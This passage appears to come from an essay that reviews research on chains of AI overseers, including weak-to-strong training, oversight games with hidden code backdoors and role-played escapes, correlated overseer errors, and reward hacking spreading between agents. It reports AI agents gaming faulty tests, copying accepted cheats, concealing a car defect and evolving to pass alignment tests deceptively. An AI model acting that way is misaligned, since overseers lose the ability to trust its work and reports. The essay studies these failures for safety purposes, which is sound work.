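The AIs in these studies were OpenAI models now long out of date. Newer ones would get more of the questions right, which would give people even more reason to believe them. Recchia and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier, more encouraging experiment, in which people with a chatbot did better than people alone or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who went back and forth with the chatbot were less likely to be right than those who asked it once or not at all. People with the chatbot may have done well by answering what they knew and believing it about the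 rest. That strategy stops working once the AI knows everything they do.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

A strong system might do what its overseer wants even if the overseer makes mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by putting a small model in the position of a person and a large model in the position of a superintelligence. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, and called its score the ceiling. They measured success as

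share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 90 and the student scores 75, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only copied its supervisor would score 60 and recover none of the gap.

The student did better than its supervisor in almost every case. Burns and colleagues think this is because a large model has already learned much of what it needs in its earlier training, so the labels only have to indicate which task to do. Larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less often.

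They also tried a short succession, in which the smallest model trained a slightly larger one, which trained a larger one still, until the last trained the largest. The results differed a great deal between tasks:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered in one step | Effect of adding models of intermediate size |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive | More than 20 per cent, and often above 50 for the largest students | Small improvement |
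| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes above 40 per cent when the gap was small | Substantial improvement, especially for the largest students |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10 per cent, and almost never above 20 | No improvement |

(The results for intermediate models on the language tasks and on people's preferences come from preliminary trials.)

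Small steps helped in chess because a supervisor there could teach a slightly larger model fairly well but a much larger one hardly at all. On the other tasks, widening the gap didn't reduce the share recovered, so there was little to gain by dividing the gap into smaller steps. This counts against premise 2, because small gaps made no difference in learning what people want, the task closest to what alignment requires.

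Burns and colleagues got much better results on the language tasks with another change, which rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers even when its supervisor disagreed. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the typical share recovered rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. When the research group EleutherAI later tried several changes to the method, this was the only one that showed possible signs of helping consistently. It is a strange model for control, though, because it encourages the stronger system to overrule its supervisor, which is sensible only if that system is trying to give the right answer.

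Burns and colleagues also warn that the experiment may be easier than the real problem. Their large models had learned from text by people who could do these tasks well, whereas nobody has written down how a superintelligence should do its work. Future AIs will also be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human mistakes more easily than these models copied a small model's mistakes.

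Later work has improved considerably on the low scores of 2023. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and tried again. Anthropic reports that nine agents working in parallel recovered 97 per cent of the gap on a set of chat data after 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. But the agents could measure how well each idea worked only because someone had the correct answers, which people overseeing a superintelligence won't have.

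### AIs that do safety research

AI agents have also reduced alignment failures directly. In the study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, the agents looked for training methods and data to correct ten kinds of failure in small models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Anthropic says the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the models' original deception scores and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. The best methods also worked on tests withheld from the agents, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had worked with.

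This is impressive, and people could confirm it by running the tests. However, the agents were more capable than the models they were correcting, whereas each controller in a chain would be less capable than the system it corrects. A model could also do well on every test for deception because it has learned to recognise such tests.

AIs may be much worse at judging research than at improving a score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to compare proposals for experiments, discuss their disagreements and then revise their ratings. The study kept the 92 pairs for which the researchers had strong preferences. A typical expert would agree with these preferences an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, and random guessing would do at least that well in about 4 per cent of attempts.

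The test is small, though, and it measures agreement with experts who often disagree with one another. A reader of the forum post about *TASTE* also objected that the experts seemed to have had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the model had done little thinking and couldn't search the web. The experts and the model might both do better with more time.

A controller would need this kind of judgement to assess a plan for making its successor safe. It would also need to keep up as the systems above it improved. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

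### Which tasks a controller can check

Suppose AI 4 oversees AI 5, which is helping to rebuild the electricity grid. AI 4 can check anything AI 5 can support with evidence that doesn't require trusting AI 5, such as a valid mathematical proof or a cheaper route for a cable. It can check a random sample when a few bad cases wouldn't matter, as with 10,000 routine repair reports. It can judge a long argument if it can understand each step and a rival as capable as AI 5 is really trying to find a flawed one.

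AI 4 can't use a random sample to rule out a hidden fault in the grid's software, because a single fault could be enough to shut off the power. It can't settle by argument which towns should lose power first in a shortage, because people disagree about what would be fair. To check whether the grid will survive a rare kind of storm in twenty years, it has to rely on forecasts, and AI 5 may be better at making those than AI 4 is at judging them.

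A controller can make some of these tasks easier by refusing work it can't check. AI 4 could insist that AI 5 write simpler software and prove that the software never disconnects a hospital. The grid might then be slower and more expensive than the best one AI 5 could design, and the proof would cover only the requirements AI 4 had thought to specify.

Approving a successor is harder still. AI 4 would have to determine that AI 5 has no hidden goals and will behave well in situations neither has seen, including when AI 5 chooses AI 6. Correct answers can't prove this, and one exception could be fatal. In a standing chain, AI 4 could therefore check much of AI 5's routine work and still fail to judge whether AI 5 should be put in charge of anything.

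## Whether control survives many links

The main attraction of a chain is that an overseer should do better against a slightly more capable system than against a far more capable one. But each extra link can also fail, as with the levels in Williamson's firms. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much a smaller capability gap helps the overseer, then calculated how that benefit trades off against the added risk of failure from more links.

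Engels and colleagues call the arrangement nested scalable oversight. A trusted AI oversees a stronger one that people don't yet trust. If the oversight works, the stronger AI becomes trusted and oversees the next. Each AI replaces the last as overseer, so this is closer to a succession than to a chain in which every overseer stays in place. Engels and colleagues wanted to quantify the oversight because other dangerous technologies have numerical safety targets. American regulators, for example, want core damage in a nuclear reactor to occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

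### Scoring overseers like chess players

Chess players have Elo scores, and the difference between two scores gives each player's chance of winning. For an overseer and its opponent, the formula is

chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's score − overseer's score) ÷ 400))

The overseer wins half the time when the scores are equal, 24 per cent of the time when it is 200 points behind, and 9 per cent when it is 400 points behind.

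Engels and colleagues gave each of 14 language models a general score and, for each game, one score for overseeing and one for defeating an overseer. The general scores came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The measure is imperfect because people may vote for a pleasant answer over a clever one.

A higher general score doesn't always make a model better at a particular task. Engels and colleagues assume a curve with three parts. Below some level of general capability, *g*₁, a model is hopeless at the task and small improvements don't help, as with a toddler at chess. Above a higher level, *g*₂, it already plays as well as anyone can, like the superintelligence at noughts and crosses. In between, its task score rises in a straight line:

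task score = lowest task score + slope × (general score − *g*₁)

A slope of 2 means that every extra point of general capability adds two points at the task.

One test of the curve used programs that models wrote to play a counting game. Two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The weakest models wrote bad programs. Among mid-range models, those with greater general capability wrote better programs, and the improvement stopped once models had found the winning strategy. The curve fit the weaker models less closely.

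### Four games of oversight

Engels and colleagues then used four games that resemble oversight more closely:

- In Mafia, one of six players is secretly the culprit and removes another player each night. The five villagers, who are the overseers, discuss their suspicions and vote someone out each day.
- In Debate, the overseer is an AI that judges a three-round debate of the kind already described.
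- In Backdoor Code, one AI hides a fault in a computer program, and the overseer inspects the program and says whether it contains one.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company role-plays an escape attempt and a monitor tries to prevent it. A third AI narrates five imaginary months and decides whether the escape succeeded.

From the scores in each game, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 general points above the first overseer, using the best number of links:

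| Game | Overseers, as general capability rises | Their opponents | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Improve faster than opponents | Improve | 13.5% |
| Debate | Improve | Stay about the same | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Improve slowly | Improve quickly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Improve | Stay about the same | 9.4% |

Debate has the best figure in the table, but it is barely above the 50 per cent that a judge would get by guessing at random. In the other games, random players almost never win.

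In three of the four games, overseers gained more from general capability than their opponents did, but their estimated success rates are still low. An overseer can improve faster than its opponent and still lose if it starts far enough behind. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend designing oversight tasks so that the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from greater capability than its opponent does.

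I would not rely heavily on the exact percentages. The most capable model in the study scored only 274 points more than the least capable, so the researchers never observed a gap of 400. They estimated results for that gap by extending the straight lines and assuming that skill does not level off. The models also date from early 2025 or before and are now very weak. The shapes of the lines and their implications for a chain are more useful.

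### When another link helps

People can cross a general gap of *G* points with *n* links by making each link span *G*/*n* points. The first AI oversees one that is *G*/*n* points more capable, which oversees the next, and so on. The chain succeeds only if every link does, so its chance of success is the product of the links' chances.

The calculation is easiest when both slopes are 1, because overseers and opponents then improve at the same rate and every link has the same chance. Let *T* be the task gap, meaning how far the final system's score for defeating overseers exceeds the first overseer's score for overseeing. Then in every link the opponent is ahead by

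*d* = *T* − *G* + *G*/*n*

and the whole chain's chance of success is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400))ⁿ

The first part of *d*, *T* − *G*, is the opponent's lead over an overseer of equal general capability. It is negative if the overseer has the advantage. The second part, *G*/*n*, is the extra lead the opponent gets from being more capable, and it shrinks as people add links.

In the first case below, the general gap is 500 and the task gap is 300, so an overseer has a 200-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. In the second, the general gap is 1,000 and the task gap is 0, so the advantage is 1,000 points.

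| Links | General gap 500, task gap 300 | General gap 1,000, task gap 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 89.6% |
| 3 | 16.4% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 94.8% |
| 6 | 8.4% | 95.2% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 94.5% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 91.9% |

In the second case, people have an even chance of controlling the final system with one link and about a 95 per cent chance with six, even though the chain crosses twice the distance it does in the first case. In the first case, a second link improves the chance slightly, and each link after that reduces it.

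Both columns eventually fall because shortening a link can raise an overseer's success rate only to what it would be against an equal, which is 76 per cent in the first case and 99.7 per cent in the second. Once the links are near that limit, adding another brings almost no benefit and creates another chance to fail.

If overseers have no advantage at equal capability, adding links to a chain makes control less likely to succeed. With both gaps at 400, one link succeeds 9.1 per cent of the time, two links 5.8 per cent and four links 1.7 per cent. Even if the steps were infinitely small, each link would succeed only half the time, and ten links would rarely all succeed. Premise 2, that small steps are manageable, therefore doesn't follow from the steps being small. People who want to build a chain should first find out who wins when overseer and opponent are equally capable.

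Engels and colleagues also found that when overseers have a very large advantage, the best number of links is *G* × ln(10) ÷ 400, or about one link for every 174 points of the gap *G*. For a gap of 1,000 this gives 5.8, which rounds to the six in the table.

The slopes usually differ in practice. The outcome then depends roughly on whether overseers have the advantage on average across the whole capability gap. In Backdoor Code, overseers begin ahead, but their opponents improve faster and eventually overtake them. In the model, two links are best for a middle range of gaps. Beyond that range a single link is best again, but a single link to a far stronger system is also likely to fail.

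Even the 95 per cent in the second case is far below the standard for reactors. For a chain of ten links to fail less than once in 10,000 attempts, each link would have to fail less than about once in 100,000.

### What the calculation leaves out

Engels and colleagues tested only single links, so nobody played Mafia against an AI that had already been through a round of oversight. They calculated the results for longer chains by multiplying the single-link results, which is correct only if the links are independent. They say that dependence between real links could make errors grow or shrink.

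Errors could grow along the chain. AI 4 might approve AI 5 with a blind spot too small to count as a failure. AI 5 would then judge AI 6 with that blind spot and perhaps let through a larger one. Errors would shrink if Greenblatt and Stastny are right that sufficiently wise and honest AIs make their successors even wiser and more honest. Multiplying the links' success probabilities would overestimate the chain's reliability in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

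The calculation also assumes that an AI becomes trustworthy once its overseer has won, which the games don't show. When the villagers win at Mafia, they remove the culprit, but they don't turn the culprit into someone they can trust to judge the next game. Similarly, if AI 4 detects that AI 5 has hidden a fault in a program, AI 4 still needs an AI 5 that it can put in charge of AI 6. The formula also leaves out the possibility that AI 10 could bypass the links and get at the person or AI 3 directly.

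Other simplifications make the opponents weaker than real ones might be. The hidden faults were often obvious to people, and the AIs behaved deceptively only because they were instructed to. Some of the games could instead make oversight look harder than it is, because an AI that can describe an escape in a role-play may be unable to carry one out.

A warning is also useless if the overseer can't act on it. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) had one AI sell a used car to another for $12,600. The seller knew the car would soon need a new transmission costing about $6,000, and had instructions not to mention it. A small third model read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer of any concealment. Buyers who got warnings walked away more often, but weaker buyers often couldn't use a warning to make a fair offer and accepted a bad deal anyway. The scoring in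 Backdoor Code would have counted every correct alarm as a win for the overseer.

### Experiments with several links in a row

In 2026, researchers ran experiments with several links in sequence, but they tested whether skill passes up the chain, not whether control does. Two of these experiments extend the weak-to-strong work of Burns and colleagues, and their results conflict.

*Trust Functions* (2026) describes a chain of models that learn strategy games from one another, with each student becoming the next one's teacher. The first model has 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and the last has 14 billion. Without a filter, the last student scored 39.1. With a filter that estimated when the teacher was likely to be right and passed on only those lessons, the last student scored 48.2. The filter's advantage grew along the chain. The filtered chain also did better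 than learning directly from the weakest teacher, and even better than training on correct answers with the same budget.

*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports the opposite result. The researchers used rewards for good answers to train only the smallest model, which had half a billion parameters. Each student then produced its own answers and learned from a smaller teacher's assessment of them. All eight chains tested, the longest with four steps, did slightly worse than a single step from the smallest model to the final student. At 14 billion parameters, for example, a chain scored 76.8 per cent and the single step scored 77.7. Longer chains scored slightly lower than shorter ones.

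The filter is a plausible reason for the difference, though the two teams also used different tasks and training methods. A chain can gain from its length only if it removes some errors along the way. But the researchers trained their filters on a huge collection of chess games, and a controller deciding whether its successor is safe would have no comparable data. Also, none of the students in either experiment had a reason to mislead anyone.

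*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to the problem of control. It simulates populations of models that pass on their traits over many generations, with alignment tests influencing which ones survive. Most runs ended with deceptive models that scored well on the tests but had little real value. Alignment lasted when the evaluators kept improving and kept changing the tests. Armstrong's advice to scrap every chain that fails a check would need the same precautions.

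### When overseers fail together

Giving each link several overseers helps a great deal if their mistakes are independent, and not at all if they always make the same ones. Real overseers are normally in between. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives limits on the chance that two overseers both accept a false claim. It can't be higher than the better overseer's own error rate, or lower than the product of the two rates unless each tends to be right where the other is wrong. In the study's tests, pairs of overseers both accepted 13.3 per cent of false claims when the researchers used the models' answers. The figure fell to 9.1 per cent with probes, which read a model's internal state, but only because each probe was more accurate. The probes' mistakes were at least as closely related as those in the answers.

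Using different models helps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or share a basic design. Accurate models also had more mistakes in common than inaccurate ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that as models improve, their errors become more similar. This is a problem for a chain because the most capable models would form its upper links, which would be the hardest for people to check.

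Weaknesses shared along the chain have a different effect from those shared across one link. If ten links are each 95 per cent reliable, the whole chain holds about 60 per cent of the time if they fail independently, but 95 per cent of the time if they all fail together. By this calculation ten identical controllers are more reliable, but their failures may be harder to detect. When links fail independently, AI 3 may still be working after AI 6 has failed and may be able to report it. No controller can do this if they all fail together. Someone who relies on premise 5, that failures become apparent in time, should therefore prefer controllers that differ.

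### How cheating spread among AI agents

AIs may also fail together because one copies another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. An honest agent could hand in correct code or report the fault. Some agents instead broke their instructions by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

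Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone, and 4 per cent cheated when they saw only honest work. But when agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the automatic checker had accepted the work, they cheated 94 per cent of the time. A checker's mistake can therefore do more damage than letting one bad piece of work through, because other agents treat the acceptance as permission. If AI 4 wrongly approves a shortcut by AI 5, and AI 6 can read the record, AI 6 may take the shortcut too.

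In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats still cheated. A cheat shows other agents how to pass the test, even when it is labeled as rejected. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would help.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network, and over three rounds the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest, so the links in these networks were not independent.

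Some of Vaid's results support the hope that varied overseers will catch one another's errors. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also worked well if they came early. In one experiment with a single cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and two did after a second. But once the checker had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

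So a chain with a few stubbornly honest controllers could be much safer than one without any, provided the others hear from them before anyone approves the work. But it is hard to know which models will be stubbornly honest. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models did.

Handovers may also offer some protection. When an agent that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, it cheated 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 per cent of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent if it had not. In a succession, it might therefore be wise to give each AI only short notes from its predecessor, although the notes might leave out a warning.

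These agents were peers, and none supervised a more capable one. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they got a second problem, so the cheating didn't always last. The experiments don't give a failure rate for chains, but they are good evidence against multiplying the links' probabilities as if each AI acted independently.

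### How long control would last

A chain that works once may have to work again for every new generation of AI. Engels and colleagues give a formula for this. Let *p* be the chance that people permanently lose control in any one generation, and let τ be the time between generations. The chance that they are still in control after time *t* is

(1 − *p*)^(*t*/τ)

The time until that chance falls to one half is the control half-life:

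half-life = τ × ln(½) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

(They call *p* the Compton constant, after a perhaps apocryphal story about the physicist Arthur Compton, who supported the first nuclear test after estimating that it had less than a 3 in 100,000 chance of setting fire to the atmosphere.)

If the chance of losing control in each generation, *p*, is 5 per cent, the chance that control survives falls to half after about 13.5 generations. This half-life is 6.8 years at two generations a year and 3.4 years at four. Reducing *p* to 1 per cent would lengthen it to 69 generations, or more than 34 years at two a year. At the success rate in Debate, the highest of the four games, people would have about an even chance of losing control in the first generation.

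Generations may be getting shorter, or the steps between them larger. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. According to Mowshowitz's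 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop the pace from rising further.

If doubling the pace means twice as many generations a year, each equally risky, the half-life in years is halved. The company might instead release models as often as before but make each step twice as large. In the second worked case above, crossing 1,000 points in three steps instead of six lowers the chance of success only from 95.2 to 93.8 per cent. But these calculations assume that an overseer does its job just as well in half the time.

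AI might speed up the checking too. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates very roughly that Anthropic's researchers now work as if they had ten days for every calendar day. If safety researchers got the same benefit, they could examine each generation as thoroughly as before in much less time. This speedup is realistic for running tests but much less so for judging whether the right tests exist, which AIs still do badly.

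The half-life formula also assumes that *p* never changes. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) gives one reason it might get worse. In this theoretical model, people first favour aligned AIs and later lose control over which AIs multiply. If people then treat all AIs alike, being aligned still puts AIs at a disadvantage but brings them nothing in return, so aligned AIs become less common relative to those that serve themselves. This happens faster with more AI generations per human generation.

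Small changes in *p* from one generation to the next make a large difference to how long control lasts. If the risk starts at 5 per cent and each generation is a tenth riskier than the last, the half-life falls from 13.5 generations to about nine. If each generation instead halves the risk for the next, people have about a 90 per cent chance of never losing control.
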